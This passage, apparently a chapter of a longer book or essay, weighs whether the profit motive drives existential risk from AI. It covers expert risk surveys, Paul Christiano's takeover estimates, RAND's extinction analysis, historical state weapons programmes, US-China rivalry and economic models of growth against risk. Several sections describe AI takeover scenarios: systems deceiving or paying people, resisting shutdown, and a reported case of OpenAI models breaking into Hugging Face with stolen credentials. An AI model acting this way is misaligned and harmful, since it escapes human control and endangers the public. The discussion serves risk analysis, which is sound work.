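
Commerce contributes most directly to ecological damage, because companies sell fossil fuels and clear forests. In the extinction scenario, the world economy uses up soil, water and wildlife faster than they recover, and heats the climate. Harvests fail, governments break down, and people fight over what remains. Eventually, people can no longer survive anywhere.

The last step, from warming to extinction, is the least likely. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated in 2010 that heat and humidity would begin to make some regions unsurvivable at about 7°C of warming. At 11 or 12°C, those regions would include the places where most people now live. Under current policies, warming is projected to reach slightly less than 3°C by 2100, and even a world 12°C hotter would have cooler land nearer the poles. A runaway greenhouse effect like that on Venus would kill everyone,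 but Colin Goldblatt and Andrew Watson concluded in 2012 that carbon dioxide emissions were very unlikely to be able to cause one.

Ecological damage also tends to slow as it destroys the economy that causes it, and it usually takes decades, which gives people time to move or change what they grow. For these reasons most researchers think it could kill a great many people without killing everyone. Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in 2022 that scientists had studied the worst cases too little, especially those in which warming leads to war or makes it harder to recover from another disaster. Their criticism is fair, but in those cases the war or the other disaster would have to cause most of the deaths.

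### What experts estimate

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from climate change and other environmental damage. He warned that any of these figures could easily be three times too high or too low. The figures cover every kind of existential catastrophe, so his estimates for extinction alone would be lower.

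The survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Leigh cites, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), put its question about extinction or severe disempowerment in three versions. Each person answered one of them, and 1,321 people answered the most common one:

| Cause in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |
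| Future AI advances within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. The median for loss of control is higher than the median for AI causing such an outcome in any way, which is inconsistent because losing control is only one of those ways. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that people give higher estimates when the question names a vivid cause.

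Depending on the version of the question, between 41.2 and 51.4 per cent of respondents gave a chance greater than 10 per cent. In the later survey of 1,580 researchers, published in September 2026, more than half gave a chance of at least 10 per cent. According to Alexander, 72 per cent also wanted safety research to have higher priority. It is hard to tell whether concern had grown, because the later figure includes people who answered exactly 10 per cent, a popular round number, and the earlier one excludes them.

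Survey results also depend on who responds. About 15 per cent of the researchers invited to the 2023 survey took part, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. A University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers had a response rate of 4 per cent. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that existential threats were not their main worry. The two surveys are compatible, because somebody can think extinction has a 5 per cent chance and still worry more about misinformation. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median answer to a similar question among the audience at a Harvard event was between 40 and 60 per cent, but people who attend an event on the subject are probably more worried about it than most.

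*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned. This doesn't show who is right. They might worry more if they read more of the research, or they might not read it because they find the danger implausible.

In a forecasting tournament whose results were published in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about extinction alone, which it defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Specialists' median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 were 3 per cent from AI and 1 per cent from engineered diseases. The estimates from "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting ordinary events, were 0.38 and 0.01 per cent. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups.

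### Christiano's warning

Christiano began his Toronto lectures by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems would decide what happens on Earth and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as an ordinary person trying to stop the American military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during the takeover, or soon afterwards if they could not keep their environment habitable, but he also allowed that people might survive.

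A week later he said on a podcast that the risk for the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and much higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that he was speaking as a private citizen. A 10 per cent risk every year would add up to 27 per cent over three years. That is lower than the coin flip, but the two statements are consistent because the coin flip applies only to development at full speed.

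### Why these figures are judgements

Humanity has never gone extinct, so experts can't estimate the risk from past cases. They have to imagine how AI might develop, guess how difficult alignment will be and predict what governments will do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) acknowledges that no objective probability of doom is available. The estimates it lists include 99.9 per cent, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

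Even the format of a question can greatly change the answer. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked one group of people for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and the median was 5 per cent. Another group answered in the form "1 in X", and the median was roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. These people were not AI researchers, but the difference shows that a precise-looking estimate can be unreliable. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* similarly criticises the survey of 2,778 researchers, saying its questions were framed in a way that encourages alarm.

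Forecasts of smaller harms are easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts that experts made in May and June 2026 on questions including losses from cybercrime and whether a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. If these forecasts prove accurate, that would be some reason, though not a strong one, to trust the same experts on larger dangers.

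None of these figures measures the effect of profit-seeking. Two researchers could both put the risk from AI at 10 per cent in a survey, even if one thinks it would fall to 2 per cent if public laboratories did the work and the other thinks it would stay the same. The first attributes 8 percentage points of the risk to private investment, and the second attributes none.

### Would machines have enough power?

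Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, argues in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that fear of AGI distracts governments from the real problems of digital technology. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI write this paper?* (2024), which introduced an earlier version of his paper, lists three assumptions in stories of doom that he considers fallacies: that a machine can have general intelligence, that it will have human-like goals such as self-preservation, and that superior calculation will give it power over the physical world and human institutions.

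The objection about power is the most serious. A computer needs electricity, replacement parts and people to repair the grid. It can't make anyone sell it a mine or obey its orders just by being clever. A system that killed everyone next year would soon lose its power supply, and with it any chance of achieving a long-term goal.

However, this limit depends on how much work machines can do without people, so it weakens as companies build robots and automate factories, which they have good commercial reasons to do. Until then, a system could pay people to work for it or deceive them into doing so. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 used stolen credentials, not physical force, but that is still very far from running a power station, let alone all the industries that supply one. An AI system could also resist a shutdown without having human-like goals, just as a chess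 program protects its king without fearing death.

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) doubts that AI will improve itself without human help. He accepts that AI systems already improve parts of the software that trains them, but compares this to research on the origin of life, in which chemists can make many of a cell's components but can't assemble a cell that sustains itself. He also asks what reward could have led a machine to discover calculus or quantum mechanics. This is a reasonable challenge to predictions of a sudden explosion of intelligence. It counts for less against other dangers, because breaking into computers or replacing office workers doesn't require discoveries of that kind.

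In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity, which took decades to change factories. An invention can appear suddenly, but companies have to test it, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators before it has much effect. On this view, people will have time to notice problems, and they decide how much control to give AI.

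In November 2026, they restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They now call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they still think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence.

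Kulveit and colleagues would reply that competition gradually shortens these human delays. A system that has escaped control could also cause harm before the rest of the economy adopts it. The view of AI as a normal technology is therefore more convincing for ordinary businesses, where a failed project costs money and managers can stop it, than for the labs, which use their most capable models before anyone else does.

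### Could anything kill everyone?

A disaster that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave about 820,000 people. Most estimates of the smallest population that could recover are no more than several thousand. Some survivors would be on islands, in submarines or at Antarctic research stations, and a few isolated peoples might be largely unaffected. In 2025 Michael Vermeer and colleagues at the research organisation RAND studied how AI might cause extinction through nuclear war, disease or deliberate changes to the climate. They found that this would be extremely difficult but could not rule it out. The AI would need to have extinction as its aim, control important physical systems, deceive people and keep itself running without human help.

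The usual reply is that an AI system, unlike a flood or a virus, can keep looking for survivors. If it had permanent control of the planet, it would have centuries to find them. It might not need to look for them, though. People have wiped out many species without meaning to, by turning their habitat into farms and cities, and a system that covered the land with power stations and data centres could do the same to us.

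But such a system could spare a few people using almost none of its resources. Feeding 8 billion people takes nearly half of the world's habitable land, whereas 10,000 people could live on one small island. Extinction by this route therefore requires a system that gives human survival practically no weight, or that treats even a small group of survivors as a threat. An imperfectly aligned system might take over the world and still leave some people alive.

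## Would the danger be smaller without the profit motive?

Suppose governments had paid for all the research on frontier AI, and nobody had expected to profit from it. If profit-seeking causes the danger, people should be safer in that world. Nobody can check this directly, but governments have run several very dangerous programmes without private investors.

### Dangerous programmes without shareholders

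Money had little to do with the development of the first atomic bomb. DuPont built and ran the reactors that made the plutonium for a fee of one dollar above its costs. In 1942, physicists planning the bomb considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. They calculated that it would not, and carried on because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was not close to having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned, but nearly all his colleagues stayed, and they tested the bomb two months after Germany surrendered.

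American arms makers earned a lot from the Cold War, so profit may have enlarged the American arsenal. But the Soviet Union had no private arms makers and built more warheads. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the Soviet Union had about 40,000 in 1986, compared with an American peak of about 31,000 in 1967.

Rivalry also drove the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed an international ban in 1972, then secretly expanded the programme until it employed perhaps 60,000 people. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, but Soviet officials seem to have assumed that it was cheating. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979, the authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the leak until 1992. Soviet citizens could not sue the army, whereas American courts eventually forced tobacco companies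 to hand over their files.

Soviet whaling had less to do with rivalry. The biologists Yulia Ivashchenko and Phillip Clapham estimate that Soviet fleets killed about 180,000 whales that they never reported, mostly between 1948 and 1973. The state set each fleet a production target and paid bonuses to crews that exceeded it. A good catch led to a higher target the next year. The country had little use for much of the meat, and crews often threw it away. No shareholder gained from this, but the crews still had a financial reason to kill as many whales as they could.

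The Aral Sea, once the world's fourth-largest lake, shrank to about a tenth of its original area because Soviet planners diverted the rivers that fed it to grow cotton. They expected the sea to shrink and thought the cotton would be worth more than the fish. The people who lived around it lost their fishing industry and breathed salty, polluted dust. These harms were an ordinary externality, imposed by a ministry instead of a company.

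A programme can clearly be dangerous without private investors. These cases are less useful for estimating how much danger investors add, because they are some of the worst things governments have done, and most come from a secretive dictatorship that few critics of AI companies want to copy. Governments can also stop dangerous programmes. When President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, no shareholders lost money and no rival company took over the work.

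### Is competition itself the cause?

One reply to critics of capitalism is that competition in general causes the danger. A socialist country would also want AGI for its army and its economy. Its ministries and laboratories would compete for budgets, and its researchers would compete for prestige.

Competition inside a state doesn't always speed up its work, though. In the 1960s, rival Soviet design bureaus quarrelled over how to reach the Moon and divided the money between competing rockets, and the Soviet Union never landed anyone there.

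Markets may be better than governments at raising the huge sums that frontier AI needs. A company that builds a data centre keeps the income from it, whereas an official who proposed the same investment would gain little if it succeeded and might lose their job if it failed. Governments also have more reasons to hesitate, because AGI could bring them mass unemployment and unrest as well as growth and military power. A company can profit from replacing workers without having to deal with the unrest.

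The sums support this argument. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest $740 billion in 2026, about 2.4 per cent of American GDP, although they will spend some of it abroad or on ordinary computing. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.4 per cent of GDP in their most expensive year, according to a 2009 comparison by the Congressional Research Service.

Governments can spend much more on a technology when they are frightened. Stephen Schwartz and colleagues calculated in *Atomic Audit* (1998) that the United States had spent about $5.5 trillion, in 1996 dollars, on nuclear weapons since 1940. Before ChatGPT, no government seems to have been frightened enough by AI to spend on that scale, so without private investment, today's systems would probably have arrived later.

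If powerful AI arrives later, it is safer only if people use the extra time well. Ten more years of safety research might have reduced the risk. But Amodei argues that researchers needed powerful models to study, and if he is right, the delay might have achieved very little.

### The United States and China

Rivalry between the United States and China could drive AI development even if nobody made a profit from it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that a country that starts a race might lose it, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI it builds.

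They fear war partly because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side might overestimate its own strength. A country that saw its rival about to gain a decisive lead might also attack while it still could. They doubt that either country would readily attack a nuclear power over a technology that still looks harmless, but a race would add to the danger of any crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

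American leaders already talk as if a race with China has begun. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended building AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, and Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Yet Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, American companies are mainly racing each other, and fear of China is more of an excuse for their speed than its cause. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta would benefit, has called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

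However, acting on this fear could start the race. If the American government took over the laboratories and ran them as a military project, China might respond with one of its own. Removing private investors in this way could make everyone less safe.

Whether profit-seeking raises or lowers the risk of extinction can therefore depend on the alternative it is compared with. Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk is 10 per cent with private companies, 12 per cent with competing military programmes and 5 per cent with a shared international laboratory. Profit-seeking then raises the risk by 5 percentage points compared with the laboratory, but lowers it by 2 compared with the military programmes. A critic who compares private companies with the laboratory and a defender who compares them with the military programmes could agree on all three figures and still disagree about whether profit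 is to blame.

### How much risk is growth worth?

Any society, with or without private companies, would have to decide how much danger to accept in return for growth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but also has a constant yearly chance of killing everyone. The society can stop using it at any time and keep what it has gained. It should continue as long as:

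yearly risk × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth

For an average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or about six times a year's consumption of about $40,000. If using the AI carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, the expected loss is about 6 per cent of a year's consumption, which is low enough for using it to make sense at first. As people get richer, they value their lives more relative to extra consumption, and they should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

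How long this takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. Economists measure this with a number called risk aversion. If it is 1, every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. If it is 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before. With a yearly risk of 1 per cent, Jones finds:

| Risk aversion | Years of using the AI | Final consumption, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
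|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead, the left side of the rule starts at 12 per cent, and the society should not use the AI at all. Jones made up both risk levels as illustrations, so the model can't be used to decide what to do. But it shows that two people who agree about the danger can reasonably disagree about whether to accept it.

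Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than greater wealth does. In a second version of the model, the whole risk comes at once when people first use the AI. With a risk aversion of 2, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9 per cent in return for 10 per cent growth. Even infinite consumption would raise this only to 7.1 per cent. But if the AI also halved the ordinary death rate, the acceptable risk would be 29 per cent. This supports people who want AI mainly for its cures, provided that AI would double how long people live.

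The second result also depends on treating a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Many people would disagree, because a population that loses a tenth of its members can recover. Jones acknowledges this and says it could justify more caution. His model also leaves out safety research, which might make it better to wait.

### When people would prefer not to build it

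*The Economics of p(doom)* reaches a more cautious conclusion than Jones. It compares ordinary growth of 1.75 per cent a year with much faster growth in an AI-controlled economy. It assumes people can't keep control and still get the faster growth, because slow human decisions would hold the economy back. If risk aversion is above 1, as most estimates suggest, a planner acting for everyone might prefer not to develop the technology unless the risk could fall to zero.

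An earlier version of the paper gives figures for 30 per cent growth and a discount rate of 3 per cent. The planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of about 45 per cent with a risk aversion of 1, but only a risk below about 1 in 100,000 with a risk aversion of 2.

The second figure is low mainly because of how that version measures wellbeing. With a risk aversion of 2, its formula for wellbeing is 1 − 1/*C*, where *C* is consumption. The paper's tables imply that *C* starts at about 47,000, which seems to be in dollars. Someone who consumes that much has 99.998 per cent of the wellbeing that infinite wealth could bring, so growth can add almost nothing. The formula also makes a year of life worth about 47,000 times a year's consumption, whereas Jones uses 6 times. With Jones's value and the same growth and discount rates, the planner would accept a risk of about 8 per cent.

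That is still lower than many experts' estimates of the danger, so there is a case for caution, but it is much weaker than "1 in 100,000" suggests.

No such planner exists, which is the more important point for a critic of AI companies. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that a few political leaders or heads of AI laboratories may decide for everyone, and that their careers suggest an unusually high tolerance for existential risk. This would still be a problem even if the state owned the laboratories.

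### Can faster growth make people safer?

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that faster technological progress usually improves humanity's long-run chances of survival. In the paper's simplest model, the hazard depends only on the level of technology. If people need 50 years to get through a dangerous stage with a hazard of 0.5 per cent a year, and are safe afterwards, the chance of catastrophe is about 22 per cent. If they develop twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the chance falls to about 12 per cent.

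Stopping technological progress would be worse than either, because if the yearly hazard stayed constant at any level above zero, a catastrophe would happen sooner or later. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of a disaster that returned the world to 1924. The yearly danger might be lower than it is today, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

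This argument works only if more advanced technology eventually makes the world safe. If the hazard never falls far enough, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a second argument, that richer people are willing to pay more for protection. Their formula for the hazard is:

hazard = constant × A^α × x^β

Here *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share of its possible benefits that people choose to consume. They give up the rest for safety, for example by banning a risky process or paying for early detection of pandemics. The exponents α and β measure how strongly technology and consumption affect the hazard, and β is larger than α.

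Suppose α is 1, β is 2, and people start by consuming everything they can. If technology doubles and they change nothing, the hazard doubles. But if they consume only 60 per cent of what is now possible, the hazard falls to 2 × 0.6², or 0.72 times its old level, and consumption rises to 2 × 0.6, or 1.2 times its old level, so they are both safer and richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that under good policy the hazard can rise while people are poor and fall once they are rich. This requires high enough risk aversion, because otherwise people keep choosing more consumption over safety.

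An updated version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may be high. Until growth reaches that rate, speeding it up makes people both richer and safer. Jones's dilemma between growth and safety applies only at higher rates.

### Where the argument for speed breaks down

The simple argument's most serious limitation for AI is that it requires protection to speed up along with everything else. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, dangerous technology accelerates while safety measures improve at a fixed pace, and the chance of long-term survival falls from a positive number to zero. Critics of the AI industry fear roughly this, since companies can buy more chips much faster than governments can write laws or researchers can learn to control new systems.

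The effect of faster development also depends on the source of the danger. If each new technology carries a one-time risk, developing it sooner brings the danger forward without changing the total, unless haste also makes the technology more dangerous. Training a powerful AI whose properties nobody understands seems closer to this kind of risk than to the risk from nuclear weapons, which lasts as long as countries keep them.

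*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) examines a case in which faster science brings a dangerous period closer but not its end. People then spend an extra year in danger for every year that science speeds up. To make up for this, better science would also have to reduce the yearly extinction risk by about 2 per cent of its level.

Even rich societies may not spend money on safety. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an early draft of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work, objected that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however much they consume. During the Cold War, the richest country in history spent trillions of dollars on nuclear weapons, which supports this objection.

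The philosopher David Thorstad had a different objection to an early version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, according to *Summary*, a digest of his paper. He argued that it treated consumption as the source of the risk, although new technology is a more plausible source, and so gave little reason to expect people to reduce the risk as they got richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their newer model, in which technology raises the risk, resolves this objection.

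Neither version shows that a race for profit is safe. In the model, a planner sets good policy for the whole society, whereas a company counts only its own losses. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can raise the risk when policy fails badly enough. Their argument is a good reason not to oppose growth in general, but critics can accept it and still want AI companies to slow down until protection catches up.

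### The post-growth alternative

O'Neill and colleagues propose limiting growth directly, through caps on the energy that data centres use or "compute budgets" that restrict computing itself, along with high taxes on wasteful uses of AI. They prefer caps to efficiency because companies that find a cheaper way to make something usually make more of it.

They also want to treat AI as a global commons, which no company owns and many institutions govern together. The large laboratories would become nonprofits with collective ownership, or join an international research body like CERN, the particle physics laboratory that European countries run jointly. Developers would concentrate on tools that help people with particular problems, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, instead of agents that make decisions for people.

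Of these proposals, a compute cap would probably affect extinction risk most directly, since training the most powerful systems takes enormous computing power. Converting laboratories into nonprofits would do less by itself. OpenAI was a nonprofit when its leaders first discussed how to beat their rivals.

The preference for tools addresses the right danger, because a system that only answers questions can't easily take over anything. But customers pay more for agents, and a capable tool acts like one when a program keeps asking it what to do next and carries out each answer. A ban on agents would therefore have to cover how people use AI as well as what developers sell.

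A post-growth economy would also have less new wealth to spend on protection, which matters if Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right. This objection is not decisive, because rich countries could already afford far more safety research than they pay for, and Jones's other work suggests that they should pay for more. O'Neill and colleagues want societies to choose which technologies to adopt. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take a different view of growth, but they agree that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for making pathogens may well do more good than changing the speed of all research.

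### If only some countries joined

Some post-growth policies, such as guaranteeing everyone a job or shortening the working week, would work in a single country and make its citizens less dependent on AI companies. But an AI system that escaped control abroad would threaten those citizens as much as everyone else.

Caps on computing would be much less effective if only one country or bloc adopted them, and their effect would depend on which one did. If only the European Union adopted them, companies could build their data centres elsewhere, and the leading American laboratories would hardly be affected. If the United States adopted them, the most advanced work would slow down at once. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would catch up in about a year, so the United States might gain only about a year's delay unless China slowed down too. There is some hope that it would, because Rendall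 and colleagues think China isn't yet racing, and a country that isn't racing has less reason to exploit a rival's restraint.

A few countries might be able to impose a cap on the rest by restricting the supply of chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. If the Netherlands, Taiwan, the United States, Japan and South Korea agreed to limit production, laboratories everywhere would have less computing power, even in countries that rejected post-growth ideas. The limit would weaken as China developed its own machines or as researchers learned to train powerful systems with fewer chips. The governments and companies that earn the most from chips would also have to give up much of that income.
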